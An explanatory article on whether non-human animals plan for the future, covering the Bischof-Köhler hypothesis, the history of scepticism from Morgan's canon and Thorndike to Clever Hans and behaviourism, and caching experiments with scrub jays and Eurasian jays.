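# Planning for the future in animals, and why researchers long denied it

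## What it means to plan for the future

Researchers on animal planning ask whether animals other than humans can act now to prepare for a future situation. Most of them work in comparative psychology, which compares the minds of different species, but philosophers have joined in because the answer depends heavily on what counts as a plan. Researchers agree that animals do things that benefit them later, such as when squirrels bury nuts. They disagree about what produces such behaviour, and whether any animal other than a human ever does something because it has some idea of what is coming.

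In the evening, an orangutan picks out a tool that will get grapes from an apparatus, carries it to where it will spend the night, and brings it back the next morning, when it can reach the apparatus again. Mulcahy and Call (2006) reported behaviour of this kind in *Apes save tools for future use*, with fourteen hours between collecting the tool and using it. Why did the ape take the tool?

### Four explanations of one act

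An orangutan might keep a stick until morning without having any idea of the morning, because natural selection could have given orangutans an inherited tendency to hold on to useful sticks. In the same way, a hibernating animal may hoard food for a winter it has never lived through.

The ape may instead be attracted to the sight of the tool itself, because it has used the tool many times and received grapes afterwards. This would be associative learning, which means learning links between stimuli, actions and outcomes from experience.

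A more generous explanation is that the ape knows this tool works the apparatus and knows the apparatus is there in the mornings, so it takes the tool because the tool will be useful. It doesn't have to imagine anything to do this. The most generous explanation is that the ape also imagines tomorrow's visit, with itself in front of the grapes, and takes the tool because of what it imagines.

All four fit what the orangutan did, and they would lead to different behavior only if circumstances changed. Suppose that at dusk the ape watches a keeper replace the apparatus with another that it has met before and that needs a different tool. An ape following a routine takes the usual tool, and may keep doing so however many mornings the tool proves useless. *The evolution of foresight* (Suddendorf and Corballis, 2007) describes an experiment in which rats behaved like this. They kept storing food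 in parts of a maze where it regularly spoiled or disappeared, even though they avoided those parts when they went to collect it. An ape guided by learned value also takes the usual tool that evening, because nothing has yet made it less attractive, but the attraction fades after enough mornings without grapes. An ape that acts on knowledge switches tools the same evening, before any new reward or disappointment.

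An ape that imagines the next morning may act the same way as one that relies only on general knowledge. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs a situation in which general facts don't determine what the ape should do. For example, a rival might have snatched the ape's tool at the door yesterday, for the first time, and tonight the ape hides a spare. A sceptic can still reply that the ape has learned another fact from a single event.

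A future-directed choice is a present choice whose benefit comes later, whatever mechanism produces it, so the orangutan makes one on any of the four explanations. Planning is a narrower term for choosing a present action because of a represented future state and how the action bears on it. To represent a state is to have usable information about it while it is absent. An ape that chooses a tool because it knows the tool will be useful later is planning, and so is one that chooses it because it imagines using it. Episodic foresight means imagining a particular future event. *Role of episodic and semantic memory in episodic foresight* (Martin-Ordas et al., 2012) notes that this is also called "episodic future thinking". Mental time travel includes both episodic foresight and memory of particular past events. Explanations of behaviour by foresight or reasoning are called rich, and explanations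 by instinct or associative learning are called lean.

Imagining and planning can occur separately in people too. *Children's mental time travel into the future* (Ayson and Atance, 2024) uses the example of a holiday in Portugal to distinguish simulating an event, predicting what it will be like, intending to do something about it, and planning, which turns the intention into steps such as packing a raincoat. Someone can imagine the rain vividly without packing a raincoat, or pack one because they know Portugal is wet at that time of year, without imagining the trip at all.

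Some philosophers would rule out knowledge and imagination in animals before any experiment began. Danón (2026), in *Animal Thought*, describes Michael Dummett's view that animals without language have only "proto-thoughts", which they cannot detach from their present circumstances and activities. On that view, no animal plans for the future. Ruth Millikan allows that animals may represent distant events, but only in response to something they currently perceive that indicates those events. Experimenters can at least test her view by removing the indicator and seeing whether the animal still prepares.

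### What behaviour cannot show

Imagining tomorrow usually feels like something to a person. The psychologist Endel Tulving, who distinguished memory for facts (semantic memory) from memory for events one has lived through (episodic memory), held that episodic memory comes with a special awareness of oneself in time, which he called autonoetic, or self-knowing, consciousness. A person has this awareness when recalling the afternoon they learned that Wellington is the capital of New Zealand, but not when simply knowing the fact.

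Animals cannot report whether they merely know about an event or also experience it in their minds. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, imagines asking a rat, the day after it learned to press a lever for food, what it is about to do. The rat might answer that it will press the lever because a pellet will appear, yet have no memory of ever having pressed it. Similarly, an orangutan might know that it will want a tool tomorrow without mentally experiencing that future.

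There is good reason to think that remembering the past and imagining the future are linked in humans. Suddendorf and Corballis collect evidence that amnesic patients who cannot say what happened yesterday also cannot say what may happen tomorrow, that children begin to answer both questions accurately at around four, and that both tasks involve frontal and temporal brain activity. But most of this evidence relies on what people say. In *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory*, Kunčická, Krajčovič and colleagues (2024) exclude mental time travel and autonoetic consciousness from what experimenters can test in animals. They use the common, cautious term "episodic-like memory", which means memory of what happened, where and when, with no claim about conscious recollection.

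Suddendorf and Corballis grant that experience is private, but they argue that if mental time travel evolved for a purpose, it must have changed what animals did, because natural selection can work only on effects. They propose that this effect is flexibility, so experimenters should look for flexible preparation. That is a sensible research strategy, but it leaves the original gap open, since an animal could prepare flexibly using knowledge alone, without any experience of imagining the future. Martin-Ordas (2020), in *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, goes further and says that no definite method yet exists for concluding that an animal, or a young child, is truly thinking about a future event. Planning, as defined above, is easier to test because it requires the right kind of reason for acting, and an experimenter can investigate reasons by changing the circumstances.

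### The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis

Much of the experimental work tests one proposed limit on animal foresight. Suddendorf and Corballis (1997), in *Mental Time Travel and the Evolution of the Human Mind*, named it the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, after Wolfgang Köhler, Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler. As they state it, the hypothesis is that animals other than humans "cannot anticipate future needs or drive states", and so live in a present limited by their current motivation. This would mean that only humans can act for a need they do not currently feel.

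Bischof used thirst as an example. A thirsty animal looks for signs of water, searches its memory and perhaps works out a route, but it does these things only once it is thirsty. Similarly, a lion that has just eaten is no danger to nearby zebras, whereas a human who has just eaten may well kill one for a later meal.

The hypothesis allows an animal to look any distance ahead, as long as it already wants the thing at the end. Chimpanzees carry stones over long distances to places where they can crack nuts. In a 1970 experiment, a chimpanzee named Julia could choose the right key at the start of a chain of locked boxes by looking as many as five steps ahead, and she wanted the food in the last box all along. The same applies to the orangutan with its tool, since it presumably likes grapes as much in the evening as in the morning. Suddendorf and Corballis made this point about the overnight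 result in 2007, and they were right given how the hypothesis is worded.

Nobody has defined the hypothesis's terms "need" and "drive", and the 1997 paper openly relies on common sense to interpret them. Taken literally, the hypothesis is also false, because a jay or squirrel that stores food provides for a future need. Suddendorf and Corballis address this by limiting the hypothesis to flexible behaviour that is not instinctive. The restriction is fair, but it lets a determined defender dismiss almost any contrary result as the product of an instinct that can adjust in a few ways.

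To test the hypothesis that only humans can plan for a need they don't currently feel, researchers could let an animal drink until it no longer wants water, then give it the chance to secure a drink for a later situation that will make it thirsty. If it takes the chance, and neither instinct nor associative learning explains why, the hypothesis is false. Strictly speaking, one species would be enough, because the hypothesis covers every animal except humans. Suddendorf and Corballis want the same animal to pass with different needs (hunger, thirst, temperature), in different places and over different intervals, using behaviour that is not typical of its species. Their stricter standard is reasonable, because a single success often turns out to have a simpler explanation.

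Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, describe the refutation of this hypothesis as the field's "gold standard". They reason that an animal that pre-experiences a future scene should feel some of the drives that go with it, which could then motivate the animal to act now. This inference is weaker than the term "gold standard" implies. An animal might secure tomorrow's water because it knows that the far room makes it thirsty, without pre-experiencing anything. And an animal that never acts against its present appetite may still plan well for what it wants today.

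### The girl and the spoon

Tulving thought mental time travel uniquely human, and in 2005 he proposed a test that could prove him wrong. He drew it from an Estonian children's story, which Scarf, Smith and Stuart (2014), in *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down*, quote. A girl dreams that she is at a friend's birthday party, where the guests get chocolate pudding, her favourite. Everybody has to have her own spoon. The girl has none, and can only watch the others eat. The next evening she goes to bed with a spoon in her hand. (A real spoon is no use in a dream, of course, but the test concerns her reason for taking it.)

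The story contains the conditions needed for an experimental test. The girl takes the spoon in one place to use in another, so the surroundings in which she needs it cannot have triggered a habit. There is a delay, so taking the spoon is not just the first step in an unbroken sequence that ends with eating the pudding. No cue, such as a bowl or a party, is present. She also has no current need for the spoon, because there is nothing in her bedroom to eat with it. In the usual laboratory version, the animal meets a problem and later, somewhere else, chooses among several objects. One of them solves the problem, and the others, called distractors, do not.

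The condition that the problem be absent is ambiguous, because it does not specify whether the desire must be absent too. The girl loves chocolate pudding, and nothing in the story suggests that she has stopped wanting it by bedtime. Kunčická and colleagues read the test more strictly and require independence from current needs as well as from current cues. An ape could therefore pass the test on the looser reading without contradicting the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. The objection to the overnight tools rests on this possibility.

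Experiments also tend to leave out parts of the story. The girl learns from one bad evening, whereas the great apes in the studies that Scarf and colleagues review faced the same problem 14 to 17 times, so they could have solved it by associative learning. Suddendorf and his colleagues have asked for single trials for this reason, but Scarf and colleagues call that unrealistic because nobody can tell an ape what is about to happen. The girl also acts without being told to choose something, while children in these tests, as Ayson and Atance point out, are prompted by an explicit question.

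The most damaging worry, which *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020) explains, is that an animal may pick the useful object because it values that object more than the distractors at that moment, without considering what it will be good for. A choice between a spoon and worthless trinkets is therefore a very weak test of planning, and the test is much stronger if the animal has equal reason to like the other objects.

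### Two distant groups, and a quarrel over the yardstick

Most of the evidence comes from corvids and great apes. Corvids are the crow family, which includes ravens, jays and magpies, and many of them cache food (hide it to eat later). The great apes in these experiments are mainly chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, which can learn to use tools that no wild ape has seen. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived roughly 320 million years ago, so if a jay and an orangutan both plan, the ability may well have evolved twice. But a sceptic could argue that both lines inherited associative learning, which is widespread among animals, and that this could be producing the similar results.

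Suddendorf and Corballis think a successful test of animal planning should show mental time travel, the ability to imagine particular events. They ask for voluntary behaviour that solves a future problem that is not yet apparent, and they want experimenters to rule out chance, innate predispositions, learned responses and general knowledge, alone or in combination. They set this high standard because imagining particular events lets an animal prepare for something that has never happened before, which they consider the whole advantage of foresight. In 2007 they found no convincing case that met the standard, although they thought great apes might have a precursor, such as foresight limited to current needs. They did not claim to have shown that animals lack the ability.

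Osvath and Martin-Ordas (2014), in *The future of future-oriented cognition in non-humans*, argue that "future orientation" is a theoretical construct that could mislead research. They point out that every mental operation happens in the present and that only earlier causes and the current environment can influence it. They doubt that episodic cognition is the most important process in dealing with the future, and they recommend studying future-oriented cognition as researchers study social or physical cognition, without reducing it to a select set of skills. They see little doubt that great apes have future-oriented cognition.

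Osvath and Martin-Ordas seem to have the better case about planning. People often plan from knowledge alone. A traveller packs a passport because borders require one, whether or not they picture the queue at the desk, and an ape that did the equivalent would fail Suddendorf and Corballis's test. Their test suits a researcher looking for a particular human faculty in other species, but it is too strict for finding out whether the orangutan took the tool because of what taking it would lead to. The broader approach risks counting every future-directed choice as a success of some kind if its list of abilities is long enough. An experimenter who adopts it still has to find out whether the ape knew what the tool was for or had merely come to like it.

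## Why researchers came to deny foresight to animals

For much of the twentieth century, most experimental psychologists who saw an orangutan save a tool would have attributed it to habit or learned attraction without testing further. Their scepticism began as a reasonable reaction to bad evidence, because Victorian naturalists had credited animals with a great deal of reasoning, mostly on the basis of anecdotes.

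### Romanes's stories and Morgan's rule

George Romanes, a physiologist and friend of Charles Darwin, published the best-known collection of these stories, *Animal Intelligence*, in 1882. He wanted to grade the mental development of each group of animals and then relate the facts to the theory of descent. If human minds had evolved from animal ones, other species should show traces of human abilities.

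Romanes compiled anecdotes about animal intelligence more carefully than his later reputation suggests. He rejected anonymous stories. If he didn't know the observer, he considered whether the circumstances left much room for a mistake, and he looked for similar reports from independent observers. He had first tried to rely only on observers known to be competent, but the most remarkable cases usually came from unknown people. He thought this was to be expected, since the most intelligent animals would rarely happen to live near the most intelligent people. But it might also have been a sign that less competent observers were misjudging what they saw.

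These checks could show that an animal had done something, but not why. Romanes had about half a dozen reports of cats opening latched doors, and he had watched his coachman's cat hang from a door handle by one paw, press the latch with the other and push against the doorpost with its hind legs. He concluded that such cats understand how doors work and reason that a paw can do what a hand does. He was probably right about what the cat did, but he hadn't seen how it learned the behavior.

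Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a zoologist and geologist in Bristol, watched a dog learn a similar trick. His fox terrier, Tony, used to push his head between the railings by the garden gate, and one day he happened to lift the latch. Over the following weeks he spent less and less time at the wrong railings. A visitor who saw only the final behavior could easily have concluded that Tony understood latches.

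Morgan published a first version of his rule, known as Morgan's canon, in 1892 and the famous version in 1894. He wrote in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* that "in no case may we interpret an action as the outcome" of using "a higher psychical faculty" if it can be interpreted as the outcome of "one which stands lower in the psychological scale". Planning stands higher on that scale than habit, so a researcher who follows the canon will explain the orangutan's tool by habit as long as habit fits the facts.

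Morgan derived the rule from evolution. He thought that higher faculties had developed out of lower ones, so any given animal might be at a stage before the higher ones appeared. A researcher therefore needs a positive reason to suppose that the animal has them. In the 1903 edition, "lest the range of the principle be misunderstood", Morgan added that the rule doesn't exclude a higher interpretation if there is already independent evidence that the animal has the higher process. So if an ape had shown in other tests that it could plan, the rule would no longer require researchers to explain its next success by habit.

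Many of his followers overlooked this. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, a history by Thomas (1998), traces how the psychologists Wesley Mills, Margaret Washburn and Edwin Boring helped to turn the rule into a law of parsimony, which tells scientists to prefer the simplest explanation. *Morgan's Canon* (2019) dates the first confusion of this kind to 1896, two years after Morgan's book came out. Yet Morgan had already rejected this reading. He conceded that it is often simpler to say that an animal reasoned than to reconstruct a long history of practical learning, but wrote that the simplicity of an explanation is "no necessary criterion of its truth". For example, ages of erosion formed the Colorado canyon, though a sudden crack in the earth would be a simpler explanation.

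The change mattered because a preference for simple mechanisms makes no exception for independent evidence. Kimler (2000), in *Reading Morgan's Canon*, describes how the canon came to look like a demand to remove mental qualities from psychology altogether, for the sake of parsimony and rigour. Psychologists also remembered it as an attack on Romanes, though Thomas argues that it wasn't one and quotes Morgan's warm tribute to him after Romanes died.

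Morgan ended his book by saying, "in no dogmatic spirit", that the evidence then available did not justify the hypothesis that any animal is even beginning to be rational. But he also wrote, in a passage that Thomas quotes, that "the probabilities are that animals do not reason". This is a bolder claim than saying that nobody had made the case for animal reasoning. To support it, Morgan needed some further reason to think that the evidence would have turned up by then if animals did reason.

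### Cats in boxes

Edward Thorndike, then a graduate student in the United States, set out to replace the stories with measurements. He complained that dogs get lost hundreds of times without anyone writing to a journal, but when one finds its way home from Brooklyn to Yonkers, it becomes a famous anecdote. The psychologist Hearst considered Thorndike's 1898 studies the first deliberate and extended use of experiments on animal learning.

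Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden crates about 20 inches long, with food outside where they could see it. A cat could open the door by some simple act, such as pulling a loop of wire or turning a button. He timed each escape, fed the cat and put it back. At first the young cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything until they hit the loop by accident. In one of the easier boxes, one cat took 160 seconds to escape the first time, then 30, 90, 60 and 15. The cat took ten seconds on the fourteenth trial and seven on the twenty-fourth.

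Thorndike took such gradual curves as evidence that the cats did not reason. If a cat had worked out what the loop was for, its escape time should have fallen suddenly and stayed low. Instead, success seemed to strengthen one movement little by little while the useless ones faded. He allowed that a cat might master a very easy box after a single success without reasoning, so he looked for sudden mastery of the difficult boxes and found none. Two cats escaped several times from a box with a thumb latch but later failed to escape from it, which is hard to explain if they had understood how the latch worked.

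Thorndike's experiment with the thumb latch also showed how the coachman's cat could have learned to work a latch by accident. All eight cats he put in the box pressed the latch at some point while scrambling about, five got out, and three learned to go straight to it. If three cats in eight can learn this by accident in a small box, a few of the many thousands of cats in ordinary houses will learn it too. This was a good argument, and it meant that such stories could no longer serve the main purpose for which Romanes had used them.

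Thorndike's positive conclusion, that the cats had no power of inference, was weaker. Several of his boxes gave a cat little to understand. In one, the string from the loop ran outside the box, where the cat couldn't see it. In another, he let the cat out whenever it licked itself, which even a person could have discovered only by accident. Although the curves are good evidence of how cats learned in these conditions, they reveal little about what cats can do when they can see how an action opens the door.

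The experiments also did not test planning for the future, because every cat was hungry, the food was in sight, and the reward came within moments of the right action. Thorndike limited his firm conclusions to the animals he had tested and thought primates might well be different, but he put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to exempt other mammals.

### The horse that watched its questioners

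A few years later, a horse in Berlin gave psychologists another reason to be suspicious. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher, had taught the horse, Hans, to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to do arithmetic, read, and tell the time, and he answered strangers' questions as well as his owner's. In 1904 a commission that included the psychologist Carl Stumpf watched Hans and found no trickery.

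Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then tested the horse and published his findings in 1907. Hans was nearly always right when he could see someone who knew the answer, but nearly always wrong if nobody present knew it or if large blinkers hid the questioner from him.

Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small movements made by the people questioning him. After asking a question, they leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads moved up a little, and Hans stopped. They didn't know they were doing this, and Pfungst found the movements hard to suppress even after he had discovered them. He then played the part of the horse, tapping out numbers that other people were thinking of, and could usually tell from their movements when to stop.

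The case was alarming because the witnesses were honest and some were experts. Romanes's rules would not have caught the mistake, since Hans's admirers were named, gave clear reports and confirmed each other independently. Researchers learned a precaution from the case that still matters for tests of planning. If an ape chooses between a useful tool and several useless ones, and the person holding the tray knows which is which, the ape may be taking cues from that person. Researchers can prevent this by hiding the person's face and body from the ape, or by using someone who doesn't know which tool is useful.

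Hans's performance shows that an animal can seem to calculate by following cues. His case has no bearing on animals that succeed without cues, but it was easy to conclude from it that any impressive performance by an animal must involve a trick.

### Expectation leaves the vocabulary

John B. Watson went further in 1913, when he launched behaviourism, the programme of making psychology a science of observable behaviour. He wanted psychologists to predict and control what organisms do, and to stop discussing consciousness in both people and animals. He saw words such as "expects" and "intends" as leftovers from introspection, the study of one's own mind.

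Behaviourists still had to explain why animals act as though they were aiming at something. B. F. Skinner held that a rat presses a lever because food has followed earlier presses, not because food will follow this one. Clark Hull kept a kind of anticipation but treated it as a response. A rat that has eaten at the end of a maze begins to make small eating responses, such as licking or salivating, earlier and earlier on the route, and Hull proposed that the sensations from these responses help steer it towards the food.

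This discipline had some value. Saying that a rat pressed the lever because it expected food explains very little unless one can also say what would have happened if it had expected something else. Skinner's backward-looking account also fits many future-directed choices, including the orangutan's choice of a tool.

But behaviourism couldn't support the claim that only humans have foresight, because Watson and Skinner wanted to treat human purposes the same way as animal ones. For Skinner, someone who packed an umbrella was showing the effects of earlier rain. Once psychologists began talking about human expectations again, they needed separate evidence for denying that animals had them too, and behaviourist experiments had not been designed to provide it.

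### Köhler's apes and Tolman's rats

Some researchers kept studying expectation during this period. Wolfgang Köhler worked with chimpanzees on Tenerife between 1913 and 1917. He objected that Thorndike's boxes hid their workings from the animal, so he set problems in which the chimpanzees could see everything they needed. They learned to stack boxes to reach hanging fruit. One of them, Sultan, pushed one hollow stick into another to make a longer one. Often a chimpanzee would fail, stop, and then carry out the whole solution smoothly, much like the sudden improvement Thorndike had looked for in his cats.

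Experience clearly contributed. In 1945 Herbert Birch gave young chimpanzees with little experience of sticks the task of raking in food. Most of them failed, but after three days of free play with sticks they solved it quickly. They had received no food for raking during those days, so reward for that action can't be the whole explanation. They could apparently use what they had learned about sticks for a new purpose.

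Köhler was the source of the later denial that animals have foresight. In *The Mentality of Apes* he wrote that the time in which a chimpanzee lives is narrowly limited in both past and future, and he considered this and the lack of speech to be among the main differences between apes and people. His impression deserves some weight because he had spent years with these animals, but he formed it in a setting where the fruit they were trying to get was almost always in view.

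Osvath's thesis on foresight in great apes, *Planning Primates* (2010), describes a 1921 paper in which Köhler discussed the chimpanzee Sultan's long effort to shape a wooden board to fit into an apparatus containing a reward. Köhler said that preparing for something out of sight would be a greater achievement. He had never seen a chimpanzee do this, but he admitted that he had never arranged a situation in which one could.

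He also proposed an experiment. The experimenter would keep a hungry chimpanzee that already knew how to stack boxes in a room full of boxes but with no food. The experimenter would then let it into a second room, where plenty of food hung out of reach but there were no boxes and no way back. Repeating this would show whether the chimpanzee ever started carrying a box from the first room to the second. According to Osvath, more than eighty years passed before anyone attempted an experiment of this kind.

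Meanwhile, Edward Tolman at Berkeley was finding evidence of expectation in rats. He considered himself a behaviourist, but he thought rats learn what leads to what, as well as which movements to make. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a complicated maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, and its errors fell steadily. A second never found any and improved only a little. The third found no food until the eleventh day. On the twelfth, it made about as few errors as the first group.

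This is latent learning, or learning that doesn't show in behaviour until there is a reason to use it. The rats had evidently learned the layout of the maze while wandering through it unrewarded. Critics replied that the rats might have received small rewards, such as being lifted out of the maze at the end. These could account for the slight improvement before the food appeared, but they hardly explain the sudden drop in errors after a single meal.

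Tolman and Honzik also gave rats a detour problem. Three routes of different lengths led to food, and the short and middle routes shared a final stretch. When a barrier blocked the short route before the shared stretch, the rats turned back and took the middle route. When the barrier was on the shared stretch and blocked both, most rats turned back and went straight to the longest route, although they normally preferred the middle one. A rat that simply switched to its second favourite route would have run into the same barrier again. Other laboratories had mixed success in repeating this result, so it is less secure than the evidence for latent learning.

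A monkey experiment from 1928 provided another kind of evidence for expectation. Otto Tinklepaugh, who also worked at Berkeley, let monkeys watch him hide a piece of banana under a cup, then secretly replaced it with lettuce. Monkeys that would normally eat lettuce often left it alone, searched around the cup and sometimes shrieked at the people present. Their behavior is difficult to describe without saying that they expected banana.

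These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that animals only repeat rewarded movements, but they don't show that an animal can plan for tomorrow. Tolman's rats were already hungry as they ran to the food, and Tinklepaugh's monkeys already wanted the banana. A sceptic could accept all of these results and still argue that animals look ahead only to get what they want now.

### The claim that animals are confined to the present

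Norbert Bischof took up that position in 1978 and again in 1985, when Doris Bischof-Köhler also took it up, and it became the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. Osvath describes their starting points as assumptions inspired by Köhler's writings, and the proposal did not rest on any experiment designed to test it. Köhler himself thought that chimpanzees could look only a short way into the future, whereas the newer claim concerned motivation.

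In 1983, Endel Tulving wrote that only humans remember past events. According to Osvath, Tulving later said he had wanted to emphasise how distinctive episodic memory is, at a time when behaviourism was still influential. In 2005 he nevertheless extended the claim to foresight, citing the lack of evidence to the contrary.

Suddendorf and Corballis took up the Bischofs' idea in 1997. According to Osvath, their evidence was that the primatological literature contained no reports of animals preparing for future needs. They also drew on Suddendorf's 1994 survey, which asked 73 leading primatologists for anecdotes that would contradict the idea. They took the shortage of anecdotes to suggest that animals lack foresight, although Thorndike had attacked the use of anecdotes to prove animal reasoning a century earlier.

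The shortage of anecdotes is evidence that apes lack foresight only if observers would probably have recognised foresight when they saw it. A primatologist who sees a chimpanzee carrying a stone towards a nut tree can't easily tell whether the chimpanzee is already hungry, so even one that often prepared for future hunger might never produce a clear anecdote. The survey gives some reason to doubt that apes do anything spectacular of this sort in plain view, but very little reason to think they can't.

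Suddendorf had already designed a test of the hypothesis in unpublished work from 1994, which Osvath summarises. An animal moves between two rooms, one of which contains salty food and nothing to drink. Before entering that room, it chooses among several objects, including a mug that it could fill with water first. By 1997, nobody had carried out this test or Köhler's.

In a 2002 paper, William Roberts reviewed a much wider range of research to ask whether animals are stuck in time. According to Osvath, his topics included associative learning, daily rhythms, working memory and food hoarding. Roberts concluded that many animals are highly sensitive to time but that there was no evidence they have a sense of past and future. An animal can turn up for a daily meal, for instance, because its body keeps a roughly 24-hour rhythm.

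One of his examples came from a laboratory colony of capuchin monkeys that were fed biscuits once a day. They ate until they were full and threw the rest out of the cage, although they would be hungry again long before the next delivery. This looks like the failure that the Bischofs would predict. But it was an incidental observation, and nobody had checked whether the monkeys would have kept the biscuits if doing so had been easy and had clearly benefited them. Thom and Clayton point out that human shoppers buy too much when they are hungry, which suggests that present appetite also distorts how people plan for the future.

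Roberts could also consider a 1998 experiment by Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson that had made the question harder to dismiss. They let western scrub jays hide nuts and wax moth larvae, which the birds prefer but which decay quickly. The jays searched for the larvae after a short delay and for the nuts after a long one. They evidently remembered what they had hidden, where, and roughly how long ago. The experiment showed that researchers could test for such memory in birds, which can't describe what they remember. It didn't refute Roberts, because a jay might keep track of how old each store is without any sense of a past event.

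"No evidence so far" was a fair summary of the research in 2002. The phrase "stuck in time" suggests the stronger claim that researchers had looked for foresight under suitable conditions and found it missing. Osvath notes that Roberts himself later moved towards agnosticism, apparently in part because of his own experiments. The first modern proposals for what an animal without language would have to do to demonstrate foresight appeared in 2003 and 2005, after the claim that no animal could do it.

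## Storing food for a need not yet felt: experiments with jays

Eurasian jays get through a long winter mainly on food they hid the season before (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021, *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*). This makes them convenient for studying foresight, because they prepare for later without any training and an experimenter only has to count what they hid in each place.

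Jays inherit the habit of hiding food, so a jay may do it without any idea of eating the food later. De Kort, Correia and colleagues (2007), in *The control of food-caching behavior by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, found that scrub jays went on caching even when they were never rewarded for it, as long as they had no choice about where to hide the food. A bird that keeps hiding nuts it never gets back can hardly be doing so because it expects to gain from it. But when the jays could choose between two places and were rewarded for using only one, they quickly learned to use that one. Hiding food is therefore very little evidence of foresight by itself. A jay's choice of what to hide, and where, is more informative because experience can change it.

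### Rooms with and without breakfast

In 2007 Caroline Raby and her colleagues at Cambridge published the best-known test of this kind, with eight western scrub jays. Each bird had three adjoining rooms. On six consecutive days, the experimenters shut the bird, which had not eaten overnight, in one of the two end rooms for the first two hours of the morning. It always found breakfast in one end room and never in the other. The bird could eat freely for the rest of the day, but the food was powdered, so it couldn't hide any.

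On the sixth evening the experimenters gave the jays whole pine nuts for the first time and let them into both end rooms. On average, the jays hid about 16.3 items in the room where they had gone hungry and 5.4 in the room where they had eaten breakfast.

The jays had only this one evening to hide food, so they could not have learned from earlier attempts that nuts in the empty room would be more useful the next morning. They also had little present need for the nuts, because they had been free to eat for most of the day and could eat as many of the nuts as they liked. If they were providing for the next morning's hunger, they were doing something that, according to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can do.

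But perhaps the empty room made the jays feel hungry again. A jay that is hungry for a food tends to hide more of it, so the birds could have favoured that room without planning for breakfast. In a second experiment, which Zentall also describes, the jays had breakfast in both rooms, peanuts in one and kibble in the other. When they could later hide both foods, they put more kibble in the peanut room and more peanuts in the kibble room, which would have given them a more varied breakfast in either room.

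The second result is harder to explain by remembered hunger, since the jays had not gone without breakfast in either room. A sceptic could still suggest that the jays had come to feel full of peanuts when they were in the peanut room. At the time, the comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth told Science News, in *Bird Plans*, that these were the first results in any animal that "unambiguously" met the criteria for planning. She later suggested one of the main alternative explanations.

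### Setting present appetite against later appetite

Someone who has just eaten a large plate of pasta may still want ice cream, because eating a lot of one food reduces the appetite for that food alone. Because of this effect, called specific satiety, jays normally store less of a food they have just filled up on. An experimenter can therefore make a jay want one food while it is caching and another when it returns to its caches.

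In 2007, Sérgio Correia, Anthony Dickinson and Nicola Clayton varied what scrub jays ate before caching food and before recovering it. A bird might eat its fill of peanuts before caching and its fill of kibble before recovery, so it would want kibble while caching but peanuts at recovery. On the first trial the jays cached less of the food they were full of, as their present appetite would predict. On the second and third trials they switched to caching the food they would want later, according to Thom and Clayton's *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* (2014).

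According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis dispute this reading of the results, arguing that the jays did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable. Even if the switch was real, it came only after the jays had recovered their first stores, so they already knew how each choice had turned out.

Cheke and Clayton made the task harder in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires* (2011). They wanted to rule out the possibility that the birds had simply learned which foods were good to store, as Lucy Cheke explained in *Clever Eurasian jays plan for the future* (2011). Four Eurasian jays could hide food in two differently coloured boxes. They would want a different food when they later returned to each box, so hiding the same food in both would have been a mistake. The jays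 learned to put the appropriate food in each, even when they currently wanted the other food.

This is good evidence that a jay's present appetite does not determine what it stores. It is weaker evidence of planning, because the jays could have learned from earlier trials. Cheke said that "we don't know what they know, we only know what they're doing".

Researchers have used thirst to test whether mammals that don't cache food act on a need they don't yet feel. In 2006 Mariam Naqshbandi and William Roberts gave squirrel monkeys a choice between a small and a large helping of dates, which make them thirsty. Monkeys that took the large helping had to wait longer for water. The monkeys normally preferred more dates, but they came to choose the small helping, even though they were not yet thirsty when they chose. Rats given a similar choice did not change their preference. Regina Paxton and Robert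 Hampton later tried a version with rhesus macaques, which also kept choosing the larger helping.

The squirrel monkeys succeeded, but they changed their preference over repeated trials, so they could have learned to dislike the large helping because a long thirst followed it. The failures are also hard to interpret. A rat that keeps taking the larger helping may be unable to foresee its thirst, may not have connected the helping with the delay before water came back, or may find the extra food worth the wait.

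### What jays remember about their stores

Whether a jay plans or learns from how its stores turned out, it has to draw on what it knows about earlier events, so it helps to know how good jays' memories are.

The 1998 experiment with worms and nuts, which gave rise to the term episodic-like memory, used a short delay of 4 hours and a long one of 124. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, set out three requirements for such a memory. The animal must remember what happened, where and when, hold these details together as one memory, and be able to use them in ways not settled when the memory formed. They think scrub jays have met all three, whereas most work on other species has concentrated on the first.

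*Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) describes evidence that scrub jays use their memories flexibly. Each day for three days, the jays hid peanuts and crickets in a different tray. On the fourth day they opened the first tray and found that the crickets had decayed, although in earlier experiments crickets had still been fresh after three days. On the fifth day they found the same in the second tray. On the sixth day they searched the third tray more for peanuts than for crickets. They had hidden those crickets before learning that crickets could spoil so soon, so they must have combined an old memory with newer information.

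Eurasian jays also remember details they had no reason to think would matter. James Davies and his colleagues trained seven of them to find food under one cup in a row of identical cups, so they only had to remember its position. In the test, the cups had different colours and patterns, and the experimenters shuffled them after hiding the food. Ten minutes later the jays chose the right cup 70 percent of the time, according to Scientific American's *Mental Time Travel Helps Birds Remember Food Stashes*.

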